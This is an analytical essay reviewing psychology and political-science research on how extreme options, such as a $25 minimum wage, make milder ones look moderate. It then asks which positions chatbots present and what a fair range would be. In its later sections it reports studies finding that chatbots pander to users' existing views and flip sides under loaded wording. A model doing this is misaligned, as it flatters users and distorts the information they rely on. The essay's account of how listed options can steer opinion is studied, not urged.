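In the low wage list of $8, $12 and $15, the $15 option has the highest value and the highest rank, so it scores 1.00. When $25 is added, the place of $15 in the range becomes (15 − 8) ÷ (25 − 8) = 0.41. It is now third of four, so its place in the ranking is (3 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 0.67. The average of the two is 0.54, so adding $25 has moved $15 from the top of the scale to just above the middle.

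The same calculation for other lists shows which changes matter most:

| Wages on the list | Score for $8 | Score for $12 | Score for $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8, $12, $15 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| $8, $12, $15, $25 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| $8, $12, $15, $50 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| $8, $12, $15, $20, $25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| $12, $15, $25 | not listed | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| $0, $8, $12, $15 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

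Making the highest figure more outrageous lowers the score for $15 surprisingly little. Replacing $25 with $50 lowers it from 0.54 to only 0.42, and no figure could bring it below 0.33, because $15 would still be third of four. Adding $20 to the list that ends at $25 lowers the score almost as much, although the range stays the same. A chatbot could therefore make $15 look milder by listing several proposals above it, none of them shocking. Leaving out $8, as the high list does, has the largest effect, lowering the score to 0.37. The last row shows the same process in the other direction, where a proposal to abolish the minimum wage makes $12 look high and $8 no longer looks like the lowest anyone would go.

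These scores assume that people see each extra dollar as an equal step. If they thought in ratios instead, going from $8 to $16 would seem as large a step as going from $16 to $32. The score for $15 would then be 0.61 after $25 is added, and the effect would still go in the same direction.

The best recent evidence concerns pay. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, asked people how satisfied they would be with various salaries, and varied what others earned for the same work. Changing the highest and lowest salaries changed people's ratings, which contradicts the theory that only rank matters. Rank also affected the ratings, which contradicts the theory that people compare a salary only with the average and the extremes. Of the six theories tested, only range-frequency theory was consistent with all the results. Outside the laboratory, Brown, Gardner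 and colleagues (2008), in *Does Wage Rank Affect Employees' Well-being?*, found in data on 16,000 British employees that satisfaction depended on where a person's wage ranked within a comparison group.

These studies don't clearly show that range effects change what people favor, even though satisfaction with pay is closer to an opinion than to a placement on a scale. Other people's pay is a legitimate reason to be unhappy with one's own, since it bears on whether the employer is being fair, whereas a proposal for a $25 minimum wage doesn't make a $15 minimum any better or worse for the workers who would get it.

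People also bring their own comparisons. Birnbaum and Rouvere describe a 1963 study that asked people of different ages at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about 10 put the midpoint at 36 on average, college students at 41, and people in their seventies at about 49. A user who remembers a $30 proposal has a wider range in mind before the chatbot answers. For her, when the chatbot adds $25 to the low list, the score for $15 falls from 0.49 to 0.41, a drop of 0.08 instead of 0.46. Range effects should therefore be largest on unfamiliar issues, where the chatbot supplies most of the examples the user knows.

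It is less clear whether such a shift changes how people see a policy or only which words they use for it. Someone might call $15 "moderate" after reading about $25 and still think it would transform the economy. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract on color perception, reports that people drew the boundary of "blue" differently when blue items appeared more or less often. The mix of colors also changed which ones people considered similar in a separate task that didn't ask for color names, which suggests the shift went beyond words. The same may not hold for policies, which are much more complex than colors and more tied to people's political commitments.

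### When a model mentions $25

Psychologists use the word *assimilation* when a judgment moves toward whatever people have just considered, and *contrast* when it moves away. Anchoring is a form of assimilation, and the range effect is a form of contrast. A chatbot that mentions the $25 proposal could cause both in the same person, because the two effects apply to different questions.

Range-frequency theory predicts that people will perceive the $15 proposal's position as less extreme. Anchoring predicts little change, because the anchor is in dollars and the rating is on a scale from one political extreme to the other. But if a survey asks people to rate the $25 proposal first, a rating of 95 out of 100 could act as an anchor and pull the rating for $15 upward, making it look more extreme. The two predictions would then conflict, and if an experiment found no change in the rating, the two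 effects might have cancelled out.

Anchoring predicts that a person's own preferred wage will rise toward $25. The range effect doesn't directly predict what happens to that preference. Support for $15 might still rise, but this requires the further assumption that people like to favor something moderate, as the compromise effect suggests.

Anchoring could even work against the $15 proposal. Someone who wanted $15 and now wants $17 may see $15 as too low, although she would probably still vote for it over the current $7.25. If anchoring were the stronger effect, an extreme demand would mostly increase support for proposals closer to it, not for the milder proposal it is supposed to help in the popular version of the Overton window.

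To help separate these effects, an experiment could ask everyone to place a $15 minimum wage on a political scale, write down the minimum wage they prefer, and say whether they would vote for a $15 bill. If only the placement changed, that would indicate a range effect without a change in opinion. If preferred wages rose but support for the bill stayed the same, the anchor might have changed only the numbers people write down, as Frederick and Mochon's account implies.

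### Positions that people reject

Both effects assume that people take the extreme proposal into account. Social judgment theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961, implies that their response also depends on whether they find the proposal acceptable. People have a range of positions they can accept, a range they reject, and some in between on which they have no firm view. They see an acceptable position as closer to their own than it really is, and may move toward it. They see a position they reject as further away than it is, and a message arguing for it may fail or even push them in the opposite direction. People who care strongly about an issue tend to reject more of the positions on it.

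A small-business owner who favors $10 might accept anything from $8 to $12, have no firm view up to $15, and reject everything higher. She would reject both a $20 proposal and a $50 proposal, so neither should draw her preference upward. This seems to contradict the metastudy, which found that more extreme anchors pulled estimates further. But participants in a typical anchoring experiment aren't asked to support the anchor, whereas supporters of a $25 bill are asking for exactly that. A chatbot that mentions the bill falls somewhere in between, because it describes the proposal without asking the owner to support it. If the answer spends two paragraphs on the case for $25, she is more likely to treat it as advocacy and resist.

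What people compare also depends on how they group things. In 1992 Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless reminded some people of politicians involved in scandals, such as Richard Nixon, and then asked about trust. Compared with people who weren't reminded, they rated politicians in general as less trustworthy but other specific politicians as more trustworthy. Nixon counted as an example of politicians in general, but as a comparison for any other individual. In the same way, a $25 proposal could make $15 look milder while making the whole campaign for higher wages look more extreme. Voters might then warm to the $15 bill if they judge it on its own, but turn against it if they judge it as part of the campaign.

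An experiment could test for rejection by giving different groups a top figure of $20, $25 or $50. Range-frequency theory predicts that $15 will look milder as the top figure rises, though each extra dollar adds less to the effect. The political scientist Gabor Simonovits has tested the basic prediction that adding an extreme option makes a milder policy look more moderate. If anchoring dominates, people's own preferred wage should keep rising with the top figure. If rejection takes over, their preferred wage should stop rising or fall once the top figure is too high for most people to take seriously.

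## Does adding extreme proposals win support for milder ones?

*Centrist by Comparison* (Simonovits, 2017) directly tested the popular version of the Overton window in six survey experiments on American policy issues. All participants considered a moderately liberal policy and a moderately conservative one, and some also saw a much more liberal or much more conservative policy. In the wage example, everyone would compare $12 with $15, and only some would be told about the $25 proposal. In the last of the project's three studies, another group saw extreme policies on both sides. Adding an extreme policy made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it.

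Simonovits recruited some participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and others through the polling firm YouGov. The effects differed in size between the two groups, and he couldn't tell whether this was because the Mechanical Turk samples had too many liberals or because those participants paid more attention. He ran several small experiments instead of one large one so that the results wouldn't depend on a single issue or sample, but this made each estimate less precise.

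Participants ranked the policies, and he looked only at which of the two moderate policies each person ranked higher. Someone whose first choice was the extreme liberal policy could still count as preferring the moderate liberal policy to the moderate conservative one. The results therefore apply only to a choice between the two moderate policies. If $12, $15 and $25 were all on a ballot, the $25 proposal could take first-choice votes from $15 even if it led more people to prefer $15 to $12.

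### How can support rise if people's own positions stay the same?

In the first four experiments, participants also rated their own views on the issue, using the same liberal-to-conservative scale as for the policies. Seeing an extreme policy changed how they saw the moderate one, but Simonovits found no evidence that it changed where they placed themselves.

Support can still rise if people prefer whichever policy seems nearest to their own view. To compare the two distances, Simonovits subtracted one from the other for each participant:

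relative distance = |own position − perceived position of the liberal policy| − |own position − perceived position of the conservative policy|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. A negative result means the liberal policy seems nearer.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a voter places herself at 54 on a scale from 0 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). She places a $12 minimum wage at 40 and a $15 one at 70. Her relative distance is 16 − 14 = 2, so she prefers $12. She then reads about the $25 proposal and now places $15 at 62. Her relative distance becomes 8 − 14 = −6, so she prefers $15, although she still places herself at 54.

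How many people switch depends on how many are near the dividing line between the two policies. That line has moved from 55, halfway between 40 and 70, to 51, halfway between 40 and 62, so only people who place themselves between 51 and 55 change sides. If the public's positions follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, about 8% of people switch. If half the public is clustered around 20 and the other half around 80, almost nobody does. Simonovits likewise expected no effect in a sample where everyone held extreme views.

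This account also predicts that adding a proposal to abolish the minimum wage would make $12 look more centrist and push the dividing line back up. Two equally extreme proposals on opposite sides would roughly cancel out, so a chatbot that listed both $25 and abolition might shift support much less than one that listed only $25.

It is debatable whether the voter in this example has changed her opinion. She describes herself exactly as before but now supports a minimum wage $3 higher. She may have a firm view about wages and have corrected a mistaken impression of the $15 proposal. Or she may think of herself as slightly left of center on most things and infer from the options what a slightly left-of-center wage is. In that case, whoever writes the list has a good deal of influence over which policy she supports, and a survey that recorded only her position on the scale would not detect that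 influence.

The effect doesn't seem to be only a change in how people use the rating scale. If the $25 proposal had changed only that, people would probably have moved their own placements along with the policy's.

### Candidates, parties and government programs

The change in perception also appears outside American policy debates. Waismel-Manor and Simonovits (2017), in *The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions*, ran three survey experiments in Israel's multiparty system. Voters consistently saw a candidate as more centrist when a more extreme one appeared beside that candidate on the ideological spectrum, and the same was true of parties. Earlier models had assumed that voters judge each candidate independently.

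These results concern where voters place candidates, but voters may also care about a candidate's competence or honesty, and a more extreme rival doesn't directly affect either. A wage proposal has fewer other qualities for people to judge.

In an older study closer to the shopping experiments, *Decoy alternatives in policy choices*, Herne (1997) tested for compromise and attraction effects in choices between policies. She found that adding a third option could reverse people's preferences between two others. But the policies were highly stylized government programs, described by numerical values on several dimensions. Simonovits, who knew of no other study of this kind on policies, doubted how far the results would extend to simpler and more familiar issues. The later failures to find an attraction effect without numbers add to that doubt, because real proposals are rarely presented to people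 as sets of numerical scores. The experiment is stronger evidence that these effects can occur in political choices than that they are common in politics.

### Radical groups and moderate groups

Most of the newer tests concern social movements. Researchers use the term *radical flank effect* for a radical group's influence on support for a more moderate group in the same movement. A positive effect would be a form of contrast, in which the moderates look reasonable by comparison, while a negative effect would be a form of assimilation, or guilt by association.

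Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated radical goals from radical methods. In their first experiment, 1,117 people read about two animal rights groups. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the human use of animals. It pursued this goal either with peaceful marches and teach-ins or by blocking traffic, dousing streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence. The second group was the same for everyone and held peaceful demonstrations against the inhumane treatment of farm animals. The researchers then measured support for this second group:

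| First group's goal | First group used peaceful methods | First group used radical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Better conditions on farms | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| No human use of animals | 5.12 | 5.17 |

Across both goals, radical methods raised support for the second group from 5.01 to 5.25, or about 0.14 SD. A preregistered experiment on the climate movement found an effect of the same size.

The first group's goal made no significant difference to support for the second group. Reading about a group that wanted to end all use of animals also didn't make the second group's goal seem significantly milder. This result about goals matters more for chatbots than the one about methods, because the wage lists vary the proposals, not how people campaign for them. It also seems to conflict with the finding that extreme policies make moderate ones look more centrist.

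The conflict may be smaller than it looks. When the first group was peaceful, support for the second group was 0.22 points higher if the first group's goal was radical. Chance could easily produce that difference in groups of about 280 people, but so could a small real effect. The second group also had little room to seem milder, because its goal scored only about 2.2 for radicalness when the first group was peaceful and had a moderate goal. The goal of ending all use of animals scored 5.48. A $15 minimum wage has more room to seem milder because many people do consider it radical.

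In the first experiment, radical methods cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. Simpson and colleagues also point out that their participants read about both groups close together in time, which may favor contrast. A user who reads a list of wages in a single answer also sees the options close together, unlike someone who hears about the $25 campaign in March and the $15 bill in June.

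*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, however, reports that actions such as blocking public transportation and damaging infrastructure reduced support for climate policies, including a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions reduced support further, and support for a moderate climate group did not increase. Nylund and colleagues, by contrast, found that extreme protests hurt the activists' image but found no evidence that the protests reduced support for the cause. They ran one study with 178 psychology students in Australia and another with 511 people whose politics matched those of the UK population, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

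In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used fake newspaper articles about protest movements in two experiments, one in the UK and one in the US. The presence of a radical wing increased support for the moderates in the UK experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the US one. Chamberlain and Madsen concluded in a 2025 review, described in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, that radical groups can strengthen or weaken moderate ones.

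Part of the explanation may be whether moderates distance themselves from radicals. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, adapted the design of Simpson and colleagues. A moderate climate group either endorsed a second group or distanced itself from it, and the second group was either radical or also moderate. When the moderates distanced themselves, support for them was 0.48 SD higher if the second group was radical than if it was moderate. When they endorsed the second group, the difference was only 0.07 SD and could have been due to chance.

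A chatbot's description of a debate could matter in the same way. If it says that the sponsors of a $15 minimum wage bill oppose a $25 minimum, readers might treat the two proposals as rivals and see $15 as the restrained choice. That benefit could disappear if the chatbot describes both as stages of a single campaign, even though the figures are the same.

### When an extreme party wins seats

An election shows how many people support an extreme position, which gives voters a reason to take it more seriously. In *Do Voters Polarize When Radical Parties Enter Parliament?* (2019), Bischof and Wagner studied the 2002 Dutch election, when the Lijst Pim Fortuyn, a radical-right party about three months old, entered parliament. Before and after the election, a panel survey had asked the same people to place themselves on an 11-point scale from left to right.

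Polarization, measured as the squared distance between each person's position and the median, rose by about 7% on average among the 1,404 people in the analysis. The number who placed themselves at the exact midpoint fell from 929 to 805. People who identified with right-wing parties moved right, and those who identified with left-wing parties moved left.

Bischof and Wagner suggest that one movement may reflect *legitimization*, in which supporters of the new party's views felt freer to admit positions they already held. The other may reflect *backlash*, in which opponents felt a need to take a stand against views that were becoming acceptable. Neither explanation requires anyone to have been persuaded, at least in the short term.

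Right-wing voters described themselves as further right after the new far-right party appeared, which a range effect alone would not explain. The new party should have made every other position look further left, so these voters should have described themselves as more centrist. Left-wing voters' shift to the left does fit a range effect, so backlash may not explain all of that shift.

The main difficulty is that the researchers could not rule out the effects of every other event in the campaign. An assassin killed Fortuyn shortly before the election, but they found no rise in polarization among people interviewed between his death and the vote. They also examined surveys from 17 European countries between 1973 and 2016 and found that polarization rose after radical-right parties first entered parliament. The rise was about half a standard deviation, calculated from differences between countries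 and years, not between individuals. They found no similar effect for Green parties, possibly because radical-right parties broke a stronger taboo.

A position on a chatbot's list has no election result behind it, so legitimization should be weaker. It could still occur if the chatbot says that many people support the position or treats it as an ordinary part of the debate. Balcells, Martínez and vanderWilden (2025), in *Discounting extreme positions*, argue that extreme positions hurt a far-right party less once others treat the party as normal, because moderate voters doubt that the party means them. By analogy, the $25 proposal could benefit from being on the list, whether or not the $15 proposal does.

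### The dispute over deliberate window shifting

Some activists deliberately use extreme proposals to make milder ones look moderate. Beautiful Trouble's *Use your radical fringe to shift the Overton window* applies this strategy to US health care. It argues that activists who want a public option (a government insurance plan that people can choose to join) should help those who campaign for single-payer care (in which the government insures everyone), because the public option will look conservative by comparison. The guide also criticizes the left for silencing its radicals out of fear that they will discredit moderate proposals.

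Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* calls the use of extreme proposals to win support for milder ones a "mutant" version of Overton's idea. Overton relied on persuasion, whereas the mutant version involves promoting a policy for its effect on some other policy, whether or not the promoted policy makes sense. Joseph Lehman, the colleague who popularized the window after Overton's death, also rejects the idea that it is a tool for manipulation.

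The critics are right about the history, but that doesn't settle whether the strategy works. Slow Boring accepts that such framing effects exist, and that Bernie Sanders's campaign for single-payer care made Joe Biden's 2020 health plan seem moderate. It attributes this success to the merits of single-payer care, which other countries already have. As counterexamples, it says the slogan "abolish the police" made police reform politically dangerous and Donald Trump's association with racists made his immigration policies look worse. It also imagines supporters of a $15 minimum wage tolerating a campaigner for $50 because he might make their proposal seem moderate. It suggests they ask themselves whether extremists on the other side have ever made that side's milder policies look attractive to them.

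That question points to a real weakness in the strategy, but a committed opponent's answer is a poor test of the strategy. Under the nearest-option account, someone far from the dividing line wouldn't switch in either direction. The people who might switch are near the middle and have less reason to see either side as a threat. The historical cases can't show how they reacted, because too many other things changed at the same time.

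The Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window* argues that activists have confused the window with anchoring. Its example is a $40 trillion program that makes a $1.5 trillion one seem cheap. This is a contrast effect, since an anchor would raise people's estimate of the smaller program's cost. The article also blames extreme proposals for paralysis in Congress, but it doesn't separate their influence from the many other reasons bills fail.

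Extreme proposals can also work as bargaining tactics. Beautiful Trouble calls its advice "Negotiating 101", but a negotiator who opens with $25 and settles for $15 has made a concession, which can work even if nobody's view of $15 has changed. Slow Boring points out that sponsors of housing bills often accept something more modest than they first proposed. A chatbot that lists $25 isn't offering to settle for less, so the success of such tactics in a legislature is weak evidence about its influence on users.

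### From perception to a vote

The evidence is strongest for the first link, the effect of the option set on how moderate or extreme an option seems. It covers policies in the United States and candidates and parties in Israel, though the animal rights experiment is a partial exception. Simonovits's experiments also support a link from the option set to people's preferences between policies. Random assignment shows that the extreme policy changed both perception and support, but not that the change in perception caused the change in support. A direct preference for compromise could have raised support on its own. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, because they measured people's perceptions of the moderate group and their identification with it but didn't vary either independently.

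Under the nearest-option account, switching should be concentrated among people whose own positions lie between the old dividing line and the new one. If people far from both lines switched just as often, something other than perceived distance would have to explain their switching.

Some voters expect politicians to deliver only part of what they promise, and may choose candidates accordingly. Suppose a voter wants a $12 minimum wage and expects Congress to pass half of any increase above the current $7.25. A candidate who promises $12 would get her $9.63, while one who promises $15 would get her $11.13, so she prefers the $15 candidate. If the $25 proposal made the $15 plan seem less ambitious, she might like the plan less, and the same change in perception would reduce support instead of increasing it.

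Party loyalty can weaken the connection further. *Voter Decision-Making with Polarized Choices* found, in two observational studies and a survey experiment, that people respond less to candidates' positions when the candidates are far apart. They rely more on motivated reasoning, interpreting information to support the side they already favor. An extreme candidate might therefore make a rival look more centrist but also make voters care less about whether a candidate is centrist.

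There is less evidence on action, and most of it comes from stated intentions. In the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues, people who had read about a group with radical methods were about 0.13 SD more willing to attend an event or sign a petition for the moderate group. Unlike signing a petition, voting for one candidate requires giving up another. A person who now prefers a $15 minimum wage to a $12 one may still vote for a candidate who opposes both.

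## Which positions do language models present, and what would a fair range be?

In the experiments on extreme proposals, a researcher chose which policies people would see, but usually nobody makes that choice for a chatbot. Its list of possible minimum wages may end at $15 or continue to $25, depending on the text the model learned from, its later training, the developer's instructions, the web pages it retrieves and the wording of the question.

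### Where the options come from

A language model first learns to predict text, so it tends to list figures that writers often mention together. For much of the 2010s, the best-known campaign on the minimum wage demanded $15. A model that learned mostly from articles from that period could treat $15 as the top of the range, although a bill in the House now proposes $25.

Training text doesn't fully explain the political leanings of finished chatbots. According to Jabberwocking's *Commercial chatbots lean to the left*, David Rozado found that base models from OpenAI and Meta, which had only learned to predict text, scored near the political center, while the commercial chatbots he tested leaned left and libertarian. But random answers would also average out near the center, so the base models' scores don't prove that the training text was balanced.

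Base models become chatbots partly through preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the preferred kind. This can change both which positions an answer favors and how many it contains. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) links such training to longer answers that combine several views. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) found signs in early experiments that it also makes the mix of answers a model gives over many attempts less like the mix of opinions in a population. People who ask a chatbot about wages may therefore all see much the same list, instead of the different figures their friends would have suggested.

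Developers can also change a model's positions directly, though not very precisely. The New York Times gave an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, 2025, updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. xAI probably didn't intend the leftward shift, since Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke".

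Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the pages they find can determine the range of positions they present. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who warned in Politico that leading chatbots cite partisan websites and present their content as neutral news. If the top results about wages came from a group campaigning for $25, a model could summarize them accurately and still produce the high list.

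### What models will argue for

*POW* uses the Political Compass Test to map the political positions that models will express. The test uses responses to 62 propositions to place people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi asked each model to write a short essay on every proposition, because models refuse this less often than a direct question about their views. Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then rated whether each essay agreed with the proposition, disagreed or stayed neutral, and handled refusals separately. On a sample of 248 essays, its ratings of agreement or disagreement matched the researchers' own about 90% of the time.

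These essays gave each model's default position. To find its limits, the researchers told the model to write from eight extreme points of view, such as that of a left-wing authoritarian, and plotted how far in each direction its essays went. The size of its window is the share of the chart that the plotted points enclose. In the selection below, both scales run from −10 to 10, and negative scores mean left on the economic scale and libertarian on the social one.

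| Model | Default economic position | Default social position | Share of chart covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.4 | −3.2 | 56.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |
| Llama 2 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 1.7% |
| Llama 4 | −6.4 | −4.7 | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3% |

A model's default position is a poor guide to the range of positions it will argue for. DeepSeek-R1's default was near the center, and it would argue for almost nothing else, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's default was well to the left, but it would argue for positions across two-thirds of the chart. Later models tended to have defaults further to the left and wider ranges.

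Most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially libertarian. The second gap could affect how models present the minimum wage debate, since libertarians are the people most likely to propose abolishing it. But a model's willingness to write an essay for abolition may not predict whether it includes abolition in a list of positions. A model might also argue for only a narrow range of positions because it was bad at playing a role, rather than because it refused to.

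A Washington Post test from June 2026 came closer to ordinary use. The newspaper asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 70% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 43% and Grok 4.3 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built with "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the Post asked for answers of around 30 words. That leaves little room for a second side, so the models might look more balanced at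 their usual length.

### Different chatbots, different centers

A chatbot can lean to one side and still make its most extreme users more moderate. John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, found this pattern in a 2026 analysis described by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had each chatbot discuss every topic several times with simulated users. Half the users had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans, and the other half gave no sign of their politics. He matched personas with chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots partisans prefer.

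All the major chatbots nudged users toward moderate views on average, with Grok steering them to the center-right and OpenAI's GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to the center-left. Hardliners on both sides moved away from the extremes even when the chatbot knew their politics.

Some of this moderation is arithmetic. Suppose, on a scale from 0 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal), that one chatbot always argues from 60 and another from 40, and that a conversation moves a user a tenth of the way toward the chatbot's position. A user at 95 would move to 91.5 after talking to the first chatbot and to 89.5 after talking to the second. A user at 5 would move to 10.5 or 8.5. Both chatbots would moderate both users, but they would move a user at 50 to 51 or 49. Any source with a fixed position short of the extremes, such as a newspaper, would produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that either chatbot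 argues from a neutral center.

The users were also simulated, so the analysis is evidence of which way the conversations push opinions, but not of how far real people move. Since partisans prefer different chatbots, two voters could each become less extreme while learning different ideas of where the center is.

### How the user's words change the answer

A chatbot's position varies because users reveal their politics in how they ask questions. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models and ten topics, such as immigration and gun control, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some questions came in pairs that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On a five-point scale, the models' answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points, in the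 direction the terms suggested.

Assumptions built into a question had a larger effect. Questions that emphasized pressure on public services, for example, got different answers from questions that emphasized economic growth, and the average difference was 1.14 points. This figure is harder to interpret, because a model might discuss the assumption without presenting a different position on the policy.

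Changing the terms sometimes reversed which side a model supported. This happened in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for the three closed models, which varied widely. With multiple-choice answers, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each switched in less than 1%. Developers can evidently build models that are much less sensitive to loaded terms, although the study can't show which part of the models' training achieves this.

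The researchers also told models about the user. The gap between answers for a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 points for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. Each test was a single question and answer, so the study doesn't show whether the gap grows over a long conversation.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues scored which side a model took, not the range of positions it mentioned. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* measured range by comparing models' answers with the claims people made in online discussions. Models covered fewer of those claims once a user had revealed a belief. Someone who asks about a "living wage" might therefore get a list with higher figures than someone who asks about "wage mandates", and perhaps a shorter list than someone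 who shows no preference, without knowing what the others had seen.

*AI Pandering* reports that chatbots moved toward the user's initial view 60–90% of the time in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, and moved most strongly for extreme users. The users were simulated and never stated their ideology. This finding and Burn-Murdoch's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. For example, a chatbot whose usual position is 60 might move to 75 for a user at 95. That is pandering, but the chatbot would still pull the user toward a more moderate view, less strongly than if it had stayed at 60.

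Users can also bias a model's advice through the options they list. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option on a list, on nonpolitical tasks such as sorting bank customers' requests. Adding an irrelevant option typically changed the odds between the right answer and its main rival by a factor of about 1.2, even though Jev gave the new option at most 0.1% of the probability. When the researchers put the options directly into the prompt of a small general language model, the odds changed by a factor of two to three. A user who asks a chatbot to choose among $12, $15 and $25 might get different advice about $12 and $15 than a user who doesn't mention $25.

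### Who decides what is reasonable?

A chatbot can't list every position anyone has proposed, so a fair range requires a rule for what to include. The most developed proposal is *Overton pluralism*, which Sorensen and colleagues define as presenting every reasonable answer to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds accept it, and in that case the model can give that answer alone.

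The two tests for a reasonable position can produce very different lists. A false belief qualifies if enough people hold it, unless the developer adds a rule to exclude it. A wage formula from an economics paper qualifies if the evidence for it is suggestive, even if no politician has heard of it. The definition also doesn't say how large a "significant swath" is. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support, but someone still has to choose that minimum.

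How much support a viewpoint needs to count as reasonable can change which positions a chatbot presents. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. They then sorted participants into six viewpoints, based on which of one another's statements they agreed with. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, while about 5% held a mixed view that accepted regulation but affirmed gun rights. With a 10% threshold, a chatbot would leave out the mixed view.

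Developers can train models to include more viewpoints, but they need a list of viewpoints to train on. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded a small model for covering more of the perspectives on a reference list. Its average score for matching the list was 46.7 out of 100, up from 27.2 when they only prompted the same model for several perspectives. However, another model had written most of the reference perspectives, which people then reviewed. Where a situation had fewer than five, Fu and colleagues had a language model add more. The trained model therefore learned to cover a range of views that came largely from other models.

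### Five standards for one wage

Even a developer who wanted to follow human opinion would have to decide whose opinion to follow. The table applies five possible reference standards to the minimum wage, with invented evidence for each.

| Reference standard | Invented evidence | Middle figure |
|---|---|---|
| National public opinion | Half of Americans want more than $15 and half want less | $15 |
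| Party positions | One party proposes $10 and the other $17 | $13.50 |
| Expert judgment | The median economist in a survey recommends $12 | $12 |
| World opinion | The median person worldwide favors half the typical wage, which is $11 in this example | $11 |
| Midpoint of the scale | The lowest proposal is $0 and the highest is $25 | $12.50 |

A chatbot that had to call either $12 or $15 the moderate option would choose $15 if it went by public opinion, and $12 if it went by expert judgment, world opinion or the midpoint. If it went by party positions, the two would tie exactly. Someone who wanted a particular answer could probably find a respectable standard to support it.

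National public opinion has the clearest democratic appeal as a standard for a fair range, and it can reveal some positions that models leave out. In the Washington Post test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup polls cited by The Decoder. But most polls cover a single proposal, so they often can't be used to set a range.

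An average can also hide serious errors about the groups within a population. Suppose, to adapt an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), that 80% of employees and 20% of employers favor a $15 minimum wage, and that a survey includes equal numbers of each. A model that reversed the two groups' views would still correctly report 50% support overall. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research up to October 2026 and found four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four used a general population as the standard, and none looked separately at countries or at groups within them.

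Party positions are easier to look up. *POW* reports that Hartmann and colleagues used voting advice questionnaires to compare ChatGPT with political parties and found its answers closest to those of the Greens in Germany and the Netherlands. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a similar project in Denmark that tested models from several developers on statements from election candidate questionnaires. Using party positions as the standard would work better in Denmark than in the United States, where two parties dominate and a chatbot would usually have two positions to list. Parties' positions can also differ from those of their voters.

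Experts can estimate how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate, but they have no special authority on how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay.

World opinion matters because chatbots have users almost everywhere. The Post's test treated support for single-payer health care as left-leaning, but a Canadian might see it as the status quo because Canada already has public insurance of this kind. But world opinion is of little use to a Texan deciding how to vote on a state wage bill. A model could use a different standard for each country, though it would then have to describe the same policy differently to people on either side of a border.

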